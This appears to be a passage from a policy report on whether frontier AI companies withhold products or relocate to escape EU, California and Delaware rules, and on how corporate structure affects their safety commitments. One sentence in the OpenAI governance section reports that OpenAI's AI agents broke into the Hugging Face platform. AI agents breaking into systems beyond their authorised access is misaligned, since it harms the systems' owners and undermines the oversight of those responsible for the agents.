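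Europeans rarely had to wait for the highest-ranked model. The one exception in the study was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024, whose web version reached the EU 71 days late while the model was ranked highest, though European software companies could build it into their products from the first day. Delays also became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain. The study suggests that American national-security concerns may now be the greater barrier, after an American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to pull two models.

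Even so, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that technology companies increasingly name EU regulation as the main reason for late launches. The difference may partly reflect what the study counts. It leaves out Apple, and Siri AI and the other assistants missing in 2026 are products built around models. Frontier models may now reach Europe on time while the assistants that use them to act on people's phones and accounts arrive late.

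Surveys are gloomier. The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, reports that six in ten small technology companies in the EU and Britain face delayed access to frontier models. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of the group's funding came from Apple, which has an obvious interest in the result. The survey may still be consistent with the GovAI study, since a single late model can affect thousands of companies. Jones (2025) reports in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* that nearly 60% of the European companies surveyed said regulation had delayed their own product development, but so did 44% of the American ones.

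### Google's exit from China

Google's retreat from China in 2010 is the best-known case of a large technology company leaving an important market over a government's demands. Google had run a censored Chinese search engine since 2006. In January 2010 it announced that attackers in China had broken into its systems, partly to read the email of human-rights activists, and that it would stop censoring its results. In March it began redirecting Chinese users to its uncensored Hong Kong site.

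The move to Hong Kong was an attempt at regulatory arbitrage as well as an exit, because Google still offered search to people on the mainland from a territory where the censorship rules did not apply. The attempt failed because the Chinese government controls the network between Hong Kong and the mainland. The government's filters stopped many results from reaching users, and by 2014 they blocked nearly all of Google's services. Google kept some engineers in China and continued to sell advertising to Chinese companies, but it has never relaunched its search engine there.

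Google gave up much less in China than a developer would give up in Europe. It had about a third of the Chinese search market, but analysts estimated its revenue there at a few hundred million dollars a year, or 1–2% of its worldwide revenue of $23.7 billion. The hypothetical developer used earlier for cost comparisons earns 20% of its revenue in Europe. To stay in China, Google would also have had to keep censoring for the government right after an attack on its users. A European duty to document a model or test it for dangerous capabilities is much easier for a company to defend to its staff and customers.

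Lancieri and colleagues mention Google and Meta as companies that left China rather than accept censorship. Google is the clearer example, because the Chinese government had already blocked Facebook in 2009.

### Whether the rules drive products away

The delays are evidence that European rules keep products out, at least for a while. The GovAI study attributes most of them to regulation, and the difference between Siri AI on Macs and on iPhones is hard to explain otherwise. But almost every product held back before 2026 eventually arrived, and no frontier developer has left, which suggests that Europe is too valuable a market to abandon.

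Both conclusions can be true. In the earlier cost example, launching a new model six months late cost the developer a twentieth as much as staying out of Europe for a year. A developer with costs like these would often launch late and almost never leave, and this is roughly what developers have done.

The reason a product came back also matters. OpenAI changed ChatGPT to satisfy the Italian regulator, so the rule improved the product, and Italians lost access for only four weeks. Apple Intelligence arrived largely unchanged, so Europeans waited five months for what Americans already had. If a regulator had weakened a rule to get a product back, the company would have bargained successfully, and the product's return would be little evidence of how much the company needed the market.

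Many European policymakers suspect that companies delay launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. This is hard to test from outside, but companies seem more willing to withhold things they do not sell directly. Meta, which has the highest rate of delays in the GovAI study, gave its Llama models away, so keeping them from European developers cost it little immediate revenue. Apple does not charge separately for Siri and can keep selling iPhones in Europe without it. OpenAI included Sora in its paid subscriptions, so European subscribers got less for their money while it was delayed. A threat to withhold a free feature is therefore more credible than a threat to withhold a paid model, although Europe also loses less if the company carries it out.

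Delaying a product does not always harm the public. *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools* (Kroet, 2025) reports that civil-society groups argued consumers lose nothing when technology companies hold back AI tools over EU rules. That goes too far for a product that later arrives unchanged, because people could have used it safely in the meantime. The argument is more persuasive when the company has to fix the product first.

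There is still little evidence of companies withholding products from Europe because of frontier-safety rules in particular. Most of the delays stem from laws on personal data and competition, which can require a company to change what it trains on or open its platform to rivals. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models are much cheaper to meet, but they would give a developer a stronger reason to withhold a model if the Commission disputed its safety evaluation and demanded changes before a European launch.

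## Threats to leave California over state AI bills

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so if they dislike a state law they can threaten to take away jobs and tax revenue as well as products. Opponents of the state's AI bills have warned of departures since 2024, but most predicted that others would leave rather than threatening to leave themselves.

### The warnings about SB 1047

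Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to test them for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) quotes a claim by Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, that companies outside California would escape these duties, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California".

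On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that the bill threatened to push technology companies out of the state. It expected developers to build elsewhere rather than install a shutdown mechanism before they began training. It also pointed out that the bill covered developers who never sold their models. This makes the threat to leave more credible, because a developer with no Californian customers gives up no revenue by leaving.

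Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Wiener five days later that she saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California, according to the letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted them, because the bill's duties did not depend on where a company was incorporated. The only withheld products she cited were Meta's multimodal models, which Meta kept out of Europe, blaming data-protection law. Lofgren then led a group of eight Californian House Democrats who opposed the bill, according to Roll Call (2024).

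OpenAI (2024) quoted Lofgren's warning in its letter of 21 August and added that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It did not say that the company itself would leave. It mainly argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, because risks such as biological weapons are a matter of national security.

### Whether moving would have avoided the bill

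Wiener had already addressed relocation in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), telling Lofgren that the duties applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they built their models, so a company could avoid them only by giving up business in the world's fifth-largest economy. He told Y Combinator that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" as centres of frontier innovation. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he called OpenAI's claim a "tired argument" that the industry had also made, wrongly, about California's data-privacy law.

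Andreessen Horowitz replied, correctly, that nothing in the text required a developer to do business in California, and the definition of a developer still specified no location when the legislature passed the bill. The firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving out of the state, but this doesn't follow, because a definition with no location covers developers in Texas as well as those in San Francisco.

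Wiener described a market-access rule, but his bill did not quite contain one. His prediction still seems better than Andreessen Horowitz's for a developer with millions of Californian users. He could have settled the matter by adding one sentence to the bill.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom said of California's position in AI on 17 September, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," and added that the bill might have a "chilling effect", according to Bloomberg (2024). He vetoed it twelve days later.

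Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but did not mention companies leaving. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, although smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also rejected OpenAI's view that such regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

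A governor whose main fear was companies leaving would have had good reason to defer to Congress. Newsom might still have found it awkward to admit that such warnings had influenced him, and his remarks in September suggest that he took the general concern seriously. Because of the veto, nobody found out whether any company would have left.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's discussions about leaving

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a lighter bill that drew on recommendations from an expert group Newsom had convened, according to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Threats to leave played little part this time. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers satisfy state law by following the EU's code of practice or making a safety agreement with a federal agency. An annotated copy of OpenAI's letter circulated as *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks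 for State Law Compliance*.

In September 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. The reported reason was the state attorney general's review of OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit business, not SB 53. The attorney general supervises charities, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. According to SFist (2025), the Journal's unnamed sources described relocation as a "last-ditch" option. A $19 billion funding deal was at stake, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

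OpenAI responded that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", as quoted in *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (Hoodline, 2025). The statement did not rule out that executives had discussed leaving.

Moving OpenAI's headquarters would probably not have ended the attorney general's review. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the office's authority over out-of-state non-profits that do business or hold charitable assets in California. OpenAI would have had to move its charitable assets too, and the attorney general could have gone to court to stop the transfer. The discussions about leaving therefore make more sense as preparation for bargaining than as a plan to avoid the review.

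In that agreement, signed on 27 October, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties, and to give 21 days' notice before moving. The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring. Sam Altman wrote afterwards that he had told the attorney general OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The notice period would give California time to prepare a legal challenge, but not the right to forbid the move.

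### Proposals for stronger laws in 2026

In September 2026 Newsom gave a working group two months to recommend how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, including whether to require developers to be able to switch off their models. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the two largest Californian start-ups responded.

In its letter of 15 October, Anthropic proposed measures that went well beyond SB 53. Independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if catastrophic harm seemed likely in the near term. The court could stop the model's release, its internal deployment or further work on it. Anthropic also wanted risk reports at least every six months and outside auditors working inside the leading companies, paid from a state-run fund that the companies would contribute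 to. It agreed that developers should be able to shut down models quickly, but warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give a false sense of security.

OpenAI sent its recommendations five days later. It supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders to block models. Two years earlier it had opposed SB 1047, which contained a shutdown requirement and outside audits. Stanciuc reports no threat by either company to leave California. They may have supported the rules partly for commercial reasons, since a company loses less from a rule that also binds its competitors.

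A court order against internal deployment would give a developer a much stronger reason to relocate than a duty to publish documents, because the order could hold back its research while competitors continued theirs. But the developer would probably have to leave before any order was issued, without knowing whether its models would ever lead to one. If it waited, then continued the forbidden work from Texas while it still had offices or customers in California, the court could punish it for contempt.

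### Where the companies have expanded

OpenAI's office leases suggest that it did not expect to leave California. In 2023 it subleased nearly 500,000 square feet from Uber in San Francisco's Mission Bay, and in late 2024 it took about 315,000 more nearby. It signed the second lease after SB 1047 had become a serious possibility, but because Newsom vetoed the bill, the lease is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done under it. In the 2025 agreement, made after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it would hire more people and expand its offices in the state. The agreement also credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs in California but does not specify how many are on its own payroll.

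Anthropic moved into Slack's former San Francisco headquarters in 2023 and took more space on the same street in 2025. Google has kept its headquarters in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park, although both have cut jobs in the Bay Area at times. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would move content-moderation teams from California to Texas, but the move had nothing to do with frontier-AI rules. Mark Zuckerberg said people would worry less about bias if the teams were in Texas.

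xAI is a useful comparison because its owner, Elon Musk, had already moved other companies out of the state. It kept its headquarters in Palo Alto through 2025 and in 2024 also moved into OpenAI's old building in San Francisco.

These companies do most of their large-scale training outside California. xAI's main cluster is in Memphis, and OpenAI's first Stargate site is in Texas. Cheaper land and faster access to power are enough to explain this, since developers were already training outside California before the state had any frontier AI law. California has relatively little training compute to lose, but it has a very large concentration of researchers.

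The companies have stayed under a law that costs them little, so their behaviour is better evidence about SB 53 than about SB 1047 or the court orders that Anthropic proposes. It also can't show how many new offices they opened elsewhere because they expected Californian rules, since companies can shift new hiring gradually and few would announce it.

### Elon Musk's moves to Texas

Musk's companies are the strongest evidence that businesses sometimes carry out threats to leave California. In May 2020 he said Tesla would move its headquarters out of the state, after a county health department kept Tesla's Fremont factory closed during the pandemic. He announced the move to Austin in October 2021. In July 2024 he announced that SpaceX and the social network X would also move their headquarters to Texas.

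For the Tesla move, Musk cited expensive housing, long commutes and a lack of room to expand in the Bay Area. For SpaceX, he called a new California law the "final straw". It stops school districts from requiring teachers to tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. He also complained about earlier laws that he thought harmed families and companies, and about crime near X's San Francisco office.

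None of these reasons concerned frontier AI. In August 2024, about six weeks after announcing the SpaceX and X moves, Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, the AI bill that others said would drive companies out of the state.

The moves were also less complete than the announcements suggested. Tesla kept its Fremont factory and opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. X closed its San Francisco headquarters but sent many of its staff to other Bay Area offices. xAI merged with SpaceX in early 2026, which gave it a parent company headquartered in Texas. The merger did not change xAI's obligations under SB 53 as long as xAI still had researchers and customers in California.

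Andreessen Horowitz's letter cited Tesla's move, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's move to Houston, and a large Apple campus in North Carolina. These are good evidence that California can lose headquarters and investment. But all three decisions came years before SB 1047, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved to save costs and recruit staff, according to the headline of the article Andreessen Horowitz cited.

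### Departures over taxes

Taxes give some founders a much larger reason to leave than AI rules do. California taxes the highest incomes, including capital gains, at 13.3%, while Texas has no personal income tax. A founder who sells shares at a gain of $1 billion could save up to $133 million by becoming a Texas resident before selling. Musk moved his residence to Texas in 2020.

In late 2025 a health workers' union proposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of billionaires living in California on 1 January 2026. Before that date, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved many of the companies that hold their private investments out of the state, but Google stayed.

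A founder's personal tax depends on where they live, and they can move without relocating the company. Moving the company too would save little corporate tax. California calculates most businesses' corporate income tax from the share of their sales made in the state, so a developer that moved to Austin would owe roughly the same Californian tax on the same Californian sales. Corporate tax therefore works like a market-access rule, applying to companies that sell in California even if they are based elsewhere.

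If a founder leaves California over taxes and later runs more of the company from Texas, some jobs may eventually follow, and a weaker AI law would not bring them back.

### Lobbying, federal preemption and lawsuits

Companies that want to avoid a state law can lobby against it, which costs less than moving. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, and Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Opponents also asked Newsom for a veto in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but objected to its basic approach of regulating the development of models rather than their misuse.

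The spending grew in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules. OpenAI also proposed a Californian ballot initiative on chatbots. Senator Steve Padilla argued in *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections* that the initiative would write existing protections into the state constitution and make them very hard to strengthen.

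Federal preemption would be better for a developer than relocation, because it removes the state law without any loss of staff or customers. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI asked for federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. The industry has since found that federal discretion also has drawbacks. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation were asking for a formal framework by June 2026, after his administration imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill.

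Companies can also sue, as xAI did in April 2026 when it asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI Act. The act required developers to disclose and reduce risks in systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. According to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*, xAI argued that the act would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change its Grok model to reflect the state's views on diversity and discrimination. xAI also complained that a patchwork of state laws would hamper innovation.

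xAI had no headquarters in Colorado to move, and the act applied to developers doing business there. To avoid it without a lawsuit, the company would have had to give up customers. The lawsuit may have helped to persuade Colorado to replace the act in May, but the legislature had already postponed it in 2025, and the Justice Department was also challenging it.

xAI had sued California too, at the end of 2025, over the state's law on publishing information about training data. Even a company whose owner had repeatedly moved headquarters to Texas chose to fight that law in court while it kept its Palo Alto office.

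### Whether the threats changed the bills

Wiener changed SB 1047 several times after criticism from the industry. The largest changes came on 15 August 2024, when he removed a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury, according to a legal summary by Bustamante. OpenAI sent its letter six days later, so its warning cannot have caused these changes.

Changes to the two bills, with the objections or requests that came before them:

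| Bill | Subject | Change | Earlier objection or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Size of model | Added a training cost of at least $100 million to the compute threshold | Start-ups feared that the bill would cover them |
| SB 1047 | Shutdown duty | Made clear that it ended once a model left the developer's possession | Open-source developers could not switch off other people's copies |
| SB 1047 | Modified models | Exempted anyone spending less than $10 million on the modification | Andreessen Horowitz said the bill covered cheap modifications |
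| SB 1047 | Frontier Model Division | Removed, though a smaller board remained | Anthropic asked for its removal; Andreessen Horowitz objected to its discretion |
| SB 1047 | Perjury penalty | Removed | Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz said it could put developers in prison |
| SB 1047 | Place of development | None | Andreessen Horowitz said developers could avoid the bill by moving |
| SB 53 | Outside audits | Removed the annual audits planned from 2030 | Industry groups opposed them |
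| SB 53 | Other governments' rules | Let the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | OpenAI asked for much broader recognition of federal and European frameworks |

Almost every change to the bill addressed a specific complaint about cost, liability or scope. Anthropic sent Wiener detailed amendments and obtained some of the most important changes. Wiener did not change the one feature that the relocation argument was about, and he dismissed the argument each time it came up. The warnings about relocation may still have contributed indirectly to the other changes by making other legislators nervous and giving Wiener a reason to settle the smaller disputes.

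There is a stronger case that the threats influenced the veto, because Newsom had publicly worried about losing California's lead. Even so, he signed SB 53 a year later, when the same companies could have moved just as easily. The second bill was much lighter, which we would expect whether he took the warnings seriously or simply meant what he wrote in the veto message.

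## Moving incorporation out of Delaware

A developer can change its state of incorporation far more easily than it can move its headquarters, but doing so changes far fewer of the laws that apply to it. OpenAI and Anthropic work mainly in San Francisco, but both are Delaware corporations. Since 2024, a small but prominent group of companies has moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas or Nevada, changing which state's law governs who controls each company and who can sue its directors. This matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic have built some of their safety commitments on Delaware corporate law.

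### What the state of incorporation controls

American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, meaning the relationships among the company, its directors and officers, and its shareholders. This internal affairs doctrine covers directors' duties, shareholders' votes and the conditions for suing directors. The Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Illinois takeover case it later distinguished in *Ross*, that a company could face conflicting demands if several states regulated these relationships.

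The doctrine does not cover a company's dealings with everyone else. A Nevada corporation that sells a dangerous car in California or employs people there must follow California's product safety and employment laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act likewise apply regardless of where the developer is incorporated.

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. Only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue if directors neglect this duty. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which would be $10 billion of stock in a private company worth $500 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough.

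States do not always follow the internal affairs doctrine. California applies some of its shareholder protections to unlisted out-of-state corporations that have most of their business and shareholders in California. In 2005, Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply those protections to a Delaware company, so the result may depend on which state's court hears the dispute.

### The Tesla ruling and SB 21

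The recent departures from Delaware accelerated after a dispute over Elon Musk's pay. In 2018 Tesla granted him options on 1% of its shares for each of 12 sets of targets (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package*). On 30 January 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, cancelled the award, initially valued at about $56 billion. The judge held that Musk had controlled the negotiations although he owned only 21.9% of the company (EIN Presswire, *Is “DExit” real?*). He therefore had to prove that the deal was entirely fair to Tesla, and the court found that he had not (O’Connell, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Tesla Compensation Package*).

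SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Tesla's shareholders voted for the same move that June and approved Musk's pay award a second time. In December, however, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that the second vote did not reinstate the award.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's 2018 pay award on 19 December 2025, eighteen months after Tesla's shareholders had voted to leave the state. It ruled only that cancellation was the wrong remedy and did not decide whether the pay was fair, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). The shareholder who had sued received $1 in damages (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*). *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award* (Sherman and Neely, 2025) points out that the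 ruling left open several of the issues that had encouraged companies to leave.

Delaware's legislature had already dealt with some of them in SB 21, which the governor signed in March 2025. Under that law, a shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board is considered controlling only if they hold at least a third of the votes and have real managerial power. Musk's 21.9% would not have been enough. SB 21 also limits which company records shareholders can demand before they sue. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Delaware Fights to Keep its Corporate Crown Amid the Rising ‘DExit’ Trend* (2026).

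Andreessen Horowitz moved its main business, AH Capital Management, from Delaware to Nevada in July 2025 despite SB 21, for reasons unrelated to AI law. The firm complained of growing uncertainty in Delaware's courts and praised Nevada's protections for directors and officers, according to Mondaq's *Reincorporation Considerations*.

### How many companies have left

Mondaq counts about 60 public companies that have changed their place of incorporation since January 2024. About half left Delaware and about 30% moved there, so Delaware had a net loss of roughly 12 companies. Only two of the departing companies were in the S&P 500. At the end of 2024, two-thirds of the Fortune 500 were incorporated in Delaware.

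Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026), which covers only large public companies, finds that Delaware had a net loss of 11 from 2024 to mid-2025, after a net gain of four in the previous two years. Akin's *Is It Time To DExit?* gives a loss of 16 for the same period, apparently without subtracting arrivals. It also reports that Delaware's share of large companies going public fell from over 80% in 2022–2024 to 77% in 2025. That decline could matter more in the long run, because a company choosing its first charter has no moving costs.

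Ten companies had reincorporated in Texas in 2026 by May, more than in all of 2025, according to Daily Journal. Dell's shareholders approved a move there from Delaware in June, although A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) notes that Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake had enough votes to pass it alone. ExxonMobil also moved to Texas, but from New Jersey. Shareholders of the bank Texas Capital Bancshares voted down a similar proposal after two firms that advise investors on how to vote opposed it.

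Texas law may not stay as attractive to company insiders. The state elected a Democratic governor in November, and a Bloomberg column in Newsday, *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), predicts that this will weaken technology magnates who want insiders to control corporate decisions. The new governor would still need the legislature to repeal the existing statutes.

### What shareholders can do about unsafe AI

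Moving a company's incorporation out of Delaware can make it harder for shareholders to hold directors responsible for safety. In Delaware, even a small shareholder can sue directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, for failing to monitor a critical risk. Boeing's directors settled such a suit for $237.5 million in 2021, after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

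Texas lets public companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3% of the shares, before bringing a derivative suit. A federal court applied this rule to a Southwest Airlines shareholder who owned 100 shares and wanted to challenge the end of free checked bags. SpaceX has adopted the 3% threshold and requires investors to take securities class actions to private arbitration, A&O Shearman reports. Delaware has banned such arbitration clauses, according to Akin.

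xAI is now part of SpaceX, so an investor who thought SpaceX's board was ignoring dangerous behaviour by xAI's Grok models would need a very large stake to bring a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% of the shares would cost $30 billion.

Leaving Delaware can affect suits that shareholders have already filed. A Delaware judge dismissed three derivative suits against Tesla because a new bylaw sent such disputes to Texas, even though the shareholders had sued before Tesla adopted it or completed its move.

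### The conditions on OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit meant to benefit all humanity. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025, she and California's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalisation in return for conditions that OpenAI accepted. The recapitalisation turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit.

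Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) only have to balance its mission against profit, so the PBC form alone would not have put safety first. OpenAI's charter therefore requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

The nonprofit received 26% of the equity, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. That stake would not normally be enough to choose a board, but special Class N shares give the nonprofit the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by the campaigners Not For Private Gain.

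| Condition | Main legal basis | If the company left Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints the directors | Class N shares in the charter | The new charter would have to recreate the shares |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Charter | The new state's law would have to allow the clause |
| Safety committee can halt a release | Nonprofit board resolution and a contract with the company | The contract would normally continue |
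| Company publishes a yearly report on its mission | Agreements with the attorneys general | No change |
| Company follows the principles in the "OpenAI Charter", a 2018 statement separate from its legal charter | Agreements with the attorneys general | No change |

Neither California's agreement with OpenAI nor the conditions Delaware announced forbid the company to reincorporate in another state. California's 21-day notice requirement covers changes such as a new mission or a headquarters move, but does not mention a new state of incorporation. Delaware requires advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which would presumably include reincorporating elsewhere.

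OpenAI would need its nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, or to change its charter in a way that particularly harmed the Class N shares, whether through a merger or otherwise. A move to Nevada would therefore need approval if the new charter dropped those shares' rights, but might not if it copied them. But the California Attorney General also relied on OpenAI's promise to include a safety clause consistent with a particular section of Delaware law. OpenAI would probably have to renegotiate that promise before moving, since neither party can end the agreement alone.

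Moving the nonprofit would be harder. Delaware's attorney general would have good reason to go to court before losing supervision of a charity with assets worth close to $200 billion. California would keep its authority over charities that operate in the state after the move.

OpenAI could therefore probably reincorporate its business with the nonprofit's consent, if it kept the conditions. The protection that consent offers depends on the nonprofit's independence. In September 2026 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The agreements required a second such director by late October.

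Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases. The campaigners still rate OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty, because its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July after earlier warning signs. OpenAI was a Delaware corporation throughout, so staying there did not guarantee that the safety clause would work.

### Anthropic's trust and xAI's lost status

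Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation and was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises it in the same way. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust held Class T shares that let it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority.

Delaware trust law allows Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to exist for a purpose instead of for named beneficiaries, and Delaware company law allows Anthropic's charter to give the trust's Class T shares their voting rights. If Anthropic became a Nevada corporation, the trust would still exist, but its power over the board would depend on the Nevada charter.

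Shareholders could also weaken the trust without leaving Delaware. Under the 2023 arrangement, a large enough supermajority can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. By default, a Delaware company can convert into another state's corporation with a simple majority of the voting shares. Unless Anthropic's charter applies the higher threshold to conversions too, shareholders might be able to remove the trust's powers more easily by reincorporating in another state.

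xAI lost its benefit status without changing states. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, which had to publish a yearly report on its social and environmental impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. State records showed that it had ended this status in May 2024, but the news only came out the following year, in a CNBC report described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

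The change probably removed little enforceable protection, since the public could not have sued over the old duties and Musk controlled the company. But the case shows that insiders can remove a public-benefit commitment fairly easily if nobody outside the company has to approve it.

Where a company is incorporated can also affect its nationality, as in the American demand that G42 become a US company, but moving from Delaware to Texas does not change a company's nationality.

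### Whether competition for charters harms investors

Lawyers have argued for half a century about whether states compete for incorporations by weakening shareholders' rights. In a 1974 article, William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom". Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from incorporations, and managers usually propose where a company incorporates, so Cary thought the state would favour managers over shareholders. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies.

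Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that if a state let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in companies incorporated there. Those companies would find it more expensive to raise money and would become cheaper to take over. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose a state whose law investors liked.

Roberta Romano tested this in 1985 with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from market movements. If a share rose 2.5% when market movements alone would have raised it 1%, the extra 1.5 percentage points are an estimate of how investors valued the news. She found that share prices rose on average when companies reincorporated, mostly in Delaware. Later studies generally found small gains or no clear effect, not the losses Cary's argument implies.

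Romano also found that companies often moved just before a public offering or a series of acquisitions. This makes the price gains hard to interpret, as Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell argued in 2002, because investors may have been reacting to those plans rather than to the move. Comparisons of company value are no more conclusive. Robert Daines estimated in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth up to 5% more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage was limited to small companies and disappeared after 1996.

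Bebchuk and Cohen reported in 2003 that states with strong laws against hostile takeovers were better at keeping local companies and attracting others. The finding supports part of Cary's argument, because such laws protect managers from the takeovers that Winter expected to discipline them. But it does not show that states weaken every kind of shareholder protection.

Most of this evidence concerns moves to Delaware, so it is of little help in judging whether moves to Texas or Nevada raise a company's value. Nevada sharply limited directors' liability in 2001. Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust found in 2014 that Nevada companies lost value afterwards, while Ofer Eldar found in 2018 that the state's lax law could benefit some small companies. Winter's argument is strongest when investors are buying shares in a new offering and can still demand a lower price. It is weaker at a company like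 Dell, where a few holders can approve a move without the other investors' support.

### When the charter protects people outside the company

Even if Winter is right about investors, the public could still lose. Suppose a safety committee costs shareholders $10 billion in expected profit but spares outsiders $50 billion in expected harm. If a new charter abolished the committee, the company's value would rise by $10 billion. An event study would record that gain, but society as a whole would have an expected loss of $40 billion.

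Investors would bear some of the harm if victims could sue. In this example, investors would want to keep the committee if the company expected to pay for more than a fifth of the damage. But a catastrophe could cost far more than the company owned, and shareholders do not have to cover the rest.

Bebchuk warned in 1992 that states competing for incorporations could neglect the interests of people outside the company. Any change to a charter that protects the public therefore needs approval from someone who does not profit from weaker safety. This requirement has to cover mergers and conversions as well as ordinary amendments, or the company could remove the protection by reincorporating.

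## Whether a frontier developer could leave its home country

A developer can move from Delaware to Texas by shareholder vote, but to leave the United States it would have to take technology and money across a national border, where the federal government has much stronger powers. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the government could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would.

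### The argument

The post concerns a company that wants to escape the American government's leverage altogether. A company that moved its headquarters to Dublin and went on renting servers in Virginia would not count, because Washington could still put pressure on it through the servers. The argument has five premises:

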